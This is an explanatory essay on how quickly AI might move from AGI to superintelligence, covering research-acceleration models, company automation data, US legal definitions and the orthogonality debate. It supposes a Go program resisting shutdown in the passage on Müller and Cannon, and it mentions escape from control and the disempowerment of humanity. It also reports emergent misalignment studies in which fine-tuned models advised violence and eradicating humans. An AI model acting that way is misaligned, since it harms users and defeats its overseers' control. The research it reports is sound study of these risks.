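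The loop could accelerate without leading to superintelligence. Improving an algorithm requires a fairly narrow set of abilities, and AI can often check the results quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could plausibly become extremely good at this and similar tasks, such as mathematics and programming, but improve slowly where tests are harder to design. Such a system would be superhuman at AI research long before it met a definition of superintelligence that covers nearly every field.

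The model is too pessimistic because it leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on chips, data and further research. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the loop through algorithms, but it could relieve some of the shortages that would otherwise stop progress.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson, a co-author of several models of explosive AI progress, rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. In the simple model above, with a 12-month first doubling, ten doublings take about 6.3 years at 1.2 and 3.4 years at 1.9.

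Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of AI automating all AI research, if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

Cunningham and colleagues use a rough value of 1 for the corresponding quantity, which is the dividing line between a slowdown and an explosion. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, such as staff and computing power for experiments. Efficiency and inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. But they also list quite different estimates of algorithmic progress. One study's estimate is 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models, and another's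 is tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in inputs, the first estimate would give a ratio of about 0.8, which implies a slowdown, and the second would give about 2.1, which implies an explosion.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to what research could achieve with a fixed supply of computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If so, part of the apparent return to research came from the growth in computing power at the same time. In an extreme case, where an algorithm brings no benefit until developers have enough computers to use it, research alone would eventually stop increasing capability.

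Experiments raise a similar difficulty. Researchers often test ideas on small models, but some results may not carry over to large ones. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments needed proportionally more computing power as training runs grew. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, so it is unclear whether experiments do need this.

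The most serious objection to the high estimates of r is that limited computing power for experiments could slow research even if AI can do everything a human researcher does. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of computers could generate far more ideas than they could test. Better judgement about which ideas to test would help, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Evidence from AI companies

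AI companies have begun to publish data on the share of their research that AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company's R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this index.

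The index can rise very quickly without a comparable change in the pace of AI development. It rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If the AI did its 26% of the work instantly while people did the other 74% at their old speed, the whole project would take 74% as long, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining tasks could hold back progress for a long time if they are also the hardest to automate.

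Spending on AI also shows rapid adoption. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2026) describes a chart from an OpenAI report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, which Willison guesses is when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, but the chart doesn't show how much more they discover with them.

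There is some evidence that AI can help with research decisions as well as code. Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But they note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

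Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. In their model, a 15% increase in research effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which raises an AI system's score by about one point. So if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive, it would lead to the next point without more people or computers, and progress would accelerate.

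They then calculated the productivity gain per point for recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required about a ninefold increase.

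Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, and a separate survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates can be badly wrong, and a 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI made them less productive. Making engineers faster also speeds up research as a whole by less, because much of it depends on computing power. But an average over the past 18 months or so may understate what the newest models add. Cunningham and colleagues believe each improvement now helps research more than earlier ones did.

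In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might not last, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid one. AI already seems to speed up AI research, though probably not by enough to sustain an acceleration on its own, and the effect seems to be growing.

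### Forecasts of the interval

Few surveys have asked directly how long the step from AGI to superintelligence might take. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The researchers answered long before anyone had data on AI that does AI research, so their estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

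Later surveys are a reason to treat any such number with caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a remarkably long time for that. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

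Recent forecasts are mostly about when AI research will speed up. In a 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this ability might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

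Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations that suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and say that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

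These dates mark the start of an acceleration, but they don't determine how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. AI might automate its own development before it counts as an AGI, and the acceleration could then take it to AGI and superintelligence in quick succession. Or it might automate the work and then run short of computing power for experiments, which could leave years between the two.

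Forecasters could narrow the range considerably with information that AI companies already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve and how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also suggest a cheap survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. If extra researchers added little without extra computing power, even fully automating research might leave a long interval between AGI and superintelligence.

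## How laws, contracts and governments use the terms

Researchers can often leave the boundary between AGI and superintelligence vague, but people who write laws and contracts have less freedom to do so, because someone may go to prison or lose a lot of money depending on which side a system falls. American politicians and companies have written several definitions, which conflict with researchers' definitions and with one another.

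### "Super Intelligence" as the federal name for AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then let his social media followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that the winner received 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

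The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, justifies the change by saying that today's "frontier systems", the most advanced ones, do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. But its definition of "SI" also covers less advanced systems, because it gives the term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives the main part of that definition: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that humans have set.

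A spam filter fits this description. Its users want to keep junk out of their inboxes, so it predicts which messages are junk and decides where to put them. Under the statute, AI systems also turn what they perceive into models and use these to formulate options for information or action. A filter that learns from examples arguably does this too when it chooses between the inbox and the junk folder for a message. The filter therefore counts as "Super Intelligence" in a federal report, although researchers would call it narrow AI.

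Congress had a good reason to define AI broadly in the statute, since it wanted to support research on all of it. But the name attached to that definition already means something else. If an agency announces that it has bought an SI system, readers can't tell whether it bought a spam filter, a chatbot or something that could outperform a whole research field.

The order has little immediate legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that it changes no statute, imposes no duties on private companies and contains no penalties. In late November, however, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*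 (2026) points out that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with an analysis of its costs, and that companies might challenge it as compelled speech. Such a rule would also make company reports less informative, because investors, like other readers, need to know which kind of system a company is describing.

### The definition that was due in November

The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress. No proposed definition appears to have been published by the start of December, and Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify whether one will be.

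The instructions to Kratsios suggest that the new definition could be much narrower than the current one. It has to reflect the capabilities that the order attributes to frontier systems, which would seem to exclude spam filters. He also has to assess whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI, which agencies use in contract requirements, reporting obligations and grant programmes, according to Mondaq. If Congress replaced that definition with one that covered only the most capable systems, ordinary software for sorting job applications might no longer fall under rules that now apply to it.

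Congress could avoid this by keeping the broad definition of AI and adding a separate one for superintelligence. Agencies would then need a name for AI that isn't superintelligent, but the order directs them not to use the obvious one, "artificial intelligence".

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026, six days before Trump signed his order. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines a system as "artificial superintelligence" if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach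 human-level performance.

This definition uses the word "match", so a machine only has to equal people to meet it, while Bostrom's definitions require a machine to outperform people by a wide margin. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the banned systems as ones that exceed human cognition, but a definition that only requires matching people describes AGI.

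The definition may exclude even less than that. It doesn't specify which humans the system has to match, and "a broad range" of tasks could be well short of most tasks. The imaginary machine described earlier outperforms all humans in six of ten cognitive domains but fails the strict test of AGI because its long-term memory is poor. Those six domains include mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, which surely makes them a broad range, so the bill would apparently ban the machine as a superintelligence even though it isn't yet an AGI.

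A prosecutor could make a similar argument about models already on the market. GPT-5 earned full marks in reading, writing and mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and Astra is considerably more capable. The provision on easy modification strengthens the argument, since changing only the harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want to ban every capable chatbot. A court might consider this, but a developer would be unwise to depend on it. People who break the bill's rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

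The clause about disempowerment instead sets a functional threshold, of the kind some researchers prefer, and is closer to the danger that worries the sponsors. But nobody can safely test whether a system can overthrow a government, so the agency that the bill would create would have to infer this from weaker evidence, such as performance in simulated cyberattacks.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until that agency had set up rules and a review process. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can count operations far more easily than they can measure intelligence, but the count is a poor guide to ability over time. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a developer could build an equally capable system after two years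 with a ninth of the operations, well below the limit.

In November, the Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were both in committee. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new majority that is eager to investigate AI companies but has not yet agreed on how to organise its work on AI. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill after that to pursue it.

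### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined the same term a year earlier, in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Their definition also includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording is so similar that Sanders and Casar's staff may well have started from the earlier bill.

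However, Hawley and Blumenthal require a system to meet three conditions. It must match or exceed people in most domains or tasks, which is more than "a broad range". It must be able to pursue broad objectives autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments. And it must have the potential to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

These extra conditions exclude many systems that Sanders and Casar's definition would include. An adviser that answered every question as well as a specialist but never acted on its own would not be a superintelligence under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. If the same adviser gave better answers than any organisation on Earth, nearly every researcher would call it a superintelligence, but it still would not qualify under the bill unless somebody could easily turn it into an autonomous agent.

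A mistake in this definition would do less harm, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Testing could therefore begin without anyone deciding whether a model was superintelligent. The programme would also give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence.

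### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The term "AGI" has had legal consequences in the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor. Microsoft originally had rights only to technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. The definition in OpenAI's charter left the board a lot of discretion. OpenAI would benefit from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so they had reason to disagree about when AGI had been reached.

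In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are much easier to check than a machine's intelligence, but they also depend on prices, competition and demand. A very good advertising system could in principle earn $100 billion without being general, and a brilliant general system might earn little if a rival gave away something similar.

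In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This took the final decision away from a party with an interest in the result, but the companies gave the panel no criteria, and experts disagree about what counts as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Marcus, for example, could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. The companies also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, although verification would still end OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft.

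The two companies removed that consequence in April 2026, when they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 whatever its technology achieved, up to a total cap. This explains Brockman's remark about contracts when OpenAI released Astra in September. To decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, the companies had tried using a board's judgement, reportedly a profit figure, and then a panel. Neither company is likely to dispute the end date or the cap.

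### Three systems under each definition

Suppose a court or agency had to classify a spam filter, a general system that matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and a system that outperforms every human organisation on virtually all tasks.

| Definition | Spam filter | Equals a skilled adult on most tasks | Beats all human organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | No | Yes | Yes, and far above it |
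| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | No | No | Yes |
| Executive order, "Super Intelligence" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar, "artificial superintelligence" | No | Apparently yes | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, "artificial superintelligence" | No | Only if it is also autonomous and might escape control by modifying itself | Only on the same conditions |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, "AGI" in the October 2025 agreement | No | A matter for the panel | Almost certainly |

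The label for the system that equals a skilled adult depends on who is using the terms. Researchers call it a Competent AGI, far short of superintelligence. Under Sanders and Casar's definition, it would apparently be a superintelligence that nobody may develop. Under the order, a federal agency that used it would have to call it "SI", as it would the spam filter. If the bill became law while the order was in force, officials would have to help ban "artificial superintelligence" while calling every permitted system "super intelligence".

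### Reasons for a low threshold, and its costs

Sanders and Casar had a plausible reason to set their threshold low. A ban that applied only once a machine could outperform all human organisations might come too late for anyone to enforce. The agency in their bill would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and would have a much better chance against a human-level system than against one that could outplan the agency. Developers also learn much of what a model can do only after they have trained it. If the step from AGI to superintelligence took only months, Congress could not wait for AGI before drafting a law. Sanders told reporters it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced if their leaders acknowledge they are losing control.

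These are good reasons to intervene early, but not necessarily to call the early stage "superintelligence" or to apply the same penalties. According to Roll Call, the bill separately bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. With those provisions and the pause in place, the sponsors could raise the threshold for superintelligence and still act early. They could, for instance, require a licence and inspections for a system that matches people in most domains and reserve the permanent ban for one that far exceeds them. The precursors would also need more careful definitions, since a chatbot that can bluff in a card game can already deceive humans.

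The current wording could ban the wrong systems. A human-level system that helped chemists find drugs might do a great deal of good and be no more able than the chemists to take over the world. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and the phrase "a broad range of domains" is open to challenge on those grounds. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

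The executive order has a low threshold for a different reason. Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and a broad definition lets the flattering name apply to all AI. This will make it harder to warn the public later about superintelligence in the older sense, because people will have heard the word used for some time to describe software that sorts their email.

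None of these definitions requires a system to have good or bad aims. Sanders and Casar's ban would cover a superintelligence that shared human values as well as one that didn't. That is defensible, since inspectors have some ways to measure what a machine can do but far fewer to confirm what it is trying to achieve. Alignment does appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with Trump on the day of the order. According to Arnold & Porter, the companies commit to monitoring their models' alignment and ensuring that the models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. A model could meet that standard by staying within the limits its operators set, whatever the operators wanted it to do.

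## Why superintelligence does not imply good values

The phrase "value-aligned superintelligence" would be redundant if greater intelligence brought good values. The best-known reason to doubt that it does is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Philosophers have challenged the thesis, and experiments on language models now provide some evidence about how far it applies to real machines.

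### The argument for orthogonality

Whether superintelligence implies good values depends largely on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses it for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which includes neither wisdom nor full rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because even an irrational man could be highly skilled at planning for what he wants, for example by scheduling all his dental surgery for Tuesdays.

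Bostrom also draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who believes her building is on fire will run out only if she also wants to live. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about what people consider good without acquiring a new final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake.

The thesis could still be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate whoever holds them. A machine might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or it might have desires strong enough to override them. Engineers might also build a machine so unlike a human that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, yet still steers events towards a goal.

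The most concrete argument is that the same planning can serve any goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, describe the standard model in AI, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o stands for each possible outcome in turn, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is how much the agent values it. The agent's knowledge of the world goes into P and its goal goes into U. Imagine a machine that operates a hydroelectric dam and is certain of these forecasts:

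| Plan | Electricity produced | Fish that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Run the turbines day and night | 100 units | 20% |
| Run them only by day | 60 units | 70% |
| Open the gates | 0 units | 95% |

If U measures electricity, the machine runs the turbines day and night. If an engineer changes U to measure surviving fish, the same machine opens the gates. Its forecasts are as accurate as before, so the change has not affected its intelligence. More accurate forecasts or a clever fourth plan would help it with either goal.

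Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In practice, an engineer also can't swap a language model's goal as simply as the dam machine's. The dam machine stores its goal separately from its forecasts, while a language model is one large network with no line of code that specifies its goal. The dam example shows only that some machines have interchangeable goals, but that is enough to support a claim about which minds are possible.

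### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis doesn't predict what developers will build. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible but hard to produce in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then reasoning as if they had shown that it is likely.

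Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal by hand. It is less obvious for language models, which learn to imitate human writing before anyone trains them for a particular job and might be quite hard to turn into an AI that only wants to count sand.

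The orthogonality thesis removes only one reason for optimism, the hope that enough intelligence would make any machine good however people had trained it. To estimate how likely a badly motivated superintelligence is, we would need to know how particular training methods affect a machine's aims, which the thesis doesn't address.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover moral truths

That hope has a serious philosophical basis in moral realism, the view that moral truths exist in the way mathematical truths do. Two civilisations that never met could both discover that there is no largest prime number, because the fact doesn't depend on who looks for it. If the wrongness of cruelty is a fact of this kind, a superintelligence should be able to discover it too. It might even make fewer mistakes than people, who often reason about morality in ways that suit their own interests.

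*Against Coercion* (2026), an essay that treats alignment as a social contract, concludes that if moral realism is true, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about values. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to. This would be a great advantage if the designers were mistaken or cruel, and would help explain how Yudkowsky's "truly perfect" Friendly AI could be right when all its programmers were wrong.

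The machine would also have to act on what it discovered. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it. The way people talk about morality gives this some support. If a man said he knew torture was wrong but saw no reason to refrain from it, many people would doubt that he understood the word "wrong". People also revise their deepest aims. As Müller and Cannon point out, someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect and decide to live differently.

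The AI researcher Craig Kaplan holds a simpler version of this view. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira that intelligent beings become more thoughtful as they become smarter, and that a superintelligence would realise that killing everybody is not a good purpose. He said that people who see a nice flower don't wipe out all the flowers just because they can. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because people have destroyed many flowers to build roads and houses without wishing them harm.

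Bostrom replies that a machine could be excellent at planning but lack whatever ability it needs to fully understand moral facts. The facts then wouldn't motivate it, even if they would motivate anyone who did fully understand them. This protects the thesis as he states it, but his definitions of superintelligence require much more than planning, and two of them mention general wisdom. So a machine that was very bad at moral reasoning would arguably not be a superintelligence.

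### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon turn this difficulty into an objection to the whole case for regarding superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They reconstruct that case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

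Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on some reading, but each requires a different meaning of "intelligence". People who predict superintelligence imagine a mind like a human one, only better, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

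The obvious repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose first that it means general intelligence in both premises. People with general intelligence can ask whether a task is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals in the same way, so they doubt that it could have just any goal.

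If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence instead, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be so dangerous. Existing chess programs play far better than any human but model only the board. In the scenarios that worry people, a chess machine realises that it could win more often if it seized the world's energy supplies or killed its opponents. To work this out, it has to reason about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason that broadly would not also ask whether winning matters.

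Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that plays Go. Writers on AI risk expect the program to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon consider the distinction between these thoughts arbitrary.

They also consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is that no goal is really better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. The other is that the machine might see what is right and have no motive to do it. They don't rule out either, but think that anyone who relies on one has to defend it. They add that they could be wrong, and that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

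### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. He thinks it is an open question how often it would do so, but argues that it would rarely change its goals as a result.

His reason is that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it already has. Bostrom gave the same reason in 2003 for expecting a friendly goal to last. If a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips were prompted to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it would normally expect the switch to mean fewer paperclips and would keep its goal.

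A machine built to maximize paperclips might change its goal under special circumstances. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine, which can read the first one's code, threatens to destroy the first machine and every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the first machine agrees, the stronger one will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Agreeing produces more paperclips, so the first machine rewrites its own goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses counterexamples that depend on the machine's surroundings to reject a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The counterexamples don't rule out a weaker version, in which each combination is possible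 in some environment.

Häggström also denies that the Go program is too limited to have moral thoughts. The program can consider any idea a human can, but may not believe it. A more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

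Someone could define "better" differently, for instance as fewer violations of the Ten Commandments. The program could then work out that killing everybody would lead to more violations. Häggström expects it to react with "Yes, but so what", since its goals concern only Go.

Häggström concedes that this reasoning could fail if three claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". All three claims are controversial among philosophers. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, would give the combination only about 34%. Häggström is sceptical of it, but he admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips,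 which the Tall Order would rule out.

Even the Tall Order might not protect people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on it would have reason to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate this view.

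Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom's thesis about planning ability doesn't by itself settle what goals a general superintelligence would have. But the case for risk needs only the fairly weak extra premise that a machine able to reflect on its goals might still keep bad ones. To refute this, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection reliably leads to good goals. The fact that people sometimes revise their goals doesn't show this, because people can also reason their way into a violent ideology. Häggström therefore has the stronger argument on the main question.

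His claim that all intelligence is instrumental is less convincing. It follows easily for a machine with one explicit goal that never changes, but a machine without such a goal might reflect on its aims and end up with almost any goals. Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting a possibility between the two extremes, in which a superintelligence's goals drift towards one of several stable end points. Developers couldn't give it any goal they liked, but its starting goals would affect which end point it reached, so someone who wanted a good outcome would still have to work on its values.

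### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can't test these arguments on a superintelligence, but they can change how a language model behaves and check whether its abilities change as well. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, or trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 requests for programming help paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

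In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions for each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, while models trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

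Models fine-tuned on bad advice still usually give harmless answers to questions on other subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three fine-tuned models answered 168 questions from outside their training subject, eight times each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the behaviour also varies across questions, and they could partly predict the results from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

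Domingues and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about whether capability and behaviour can change separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. For each kind of behaviour, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

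Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves as often as possible. For example, if a model went from misbehaving 10% of the time to 37%, its score would be 0.27 / 0.9 = 0.3. Domingues and colleagues measured capability separately, with tests of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | Average increase in bad behaviour (Δ) | Change in capability, percentage points | Change in share of coherent answers, percentage points |
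|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

In four of the models, from Llama-3.3-70B to Qwen3-32B but excluding Gemma-3-4B, behaviour became much worse while capability changed by less than two points. This is good evidence that the same abilities can go with quite different behaviour. The separation between ability and behaviour is not perfect, because those four models also gave many more incoherent answers. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers when calculating the rates of bad behaviour, but the remaining answers may not be representative. Some of Ministral-3-14B's apparent misalignment may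 be lost ability.

The study found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. The two newest models changed least, but this may not be because greater intelligence gave them better values. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain why it barely changed. The study also used only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so repeating the experiment could change the exact ranking.

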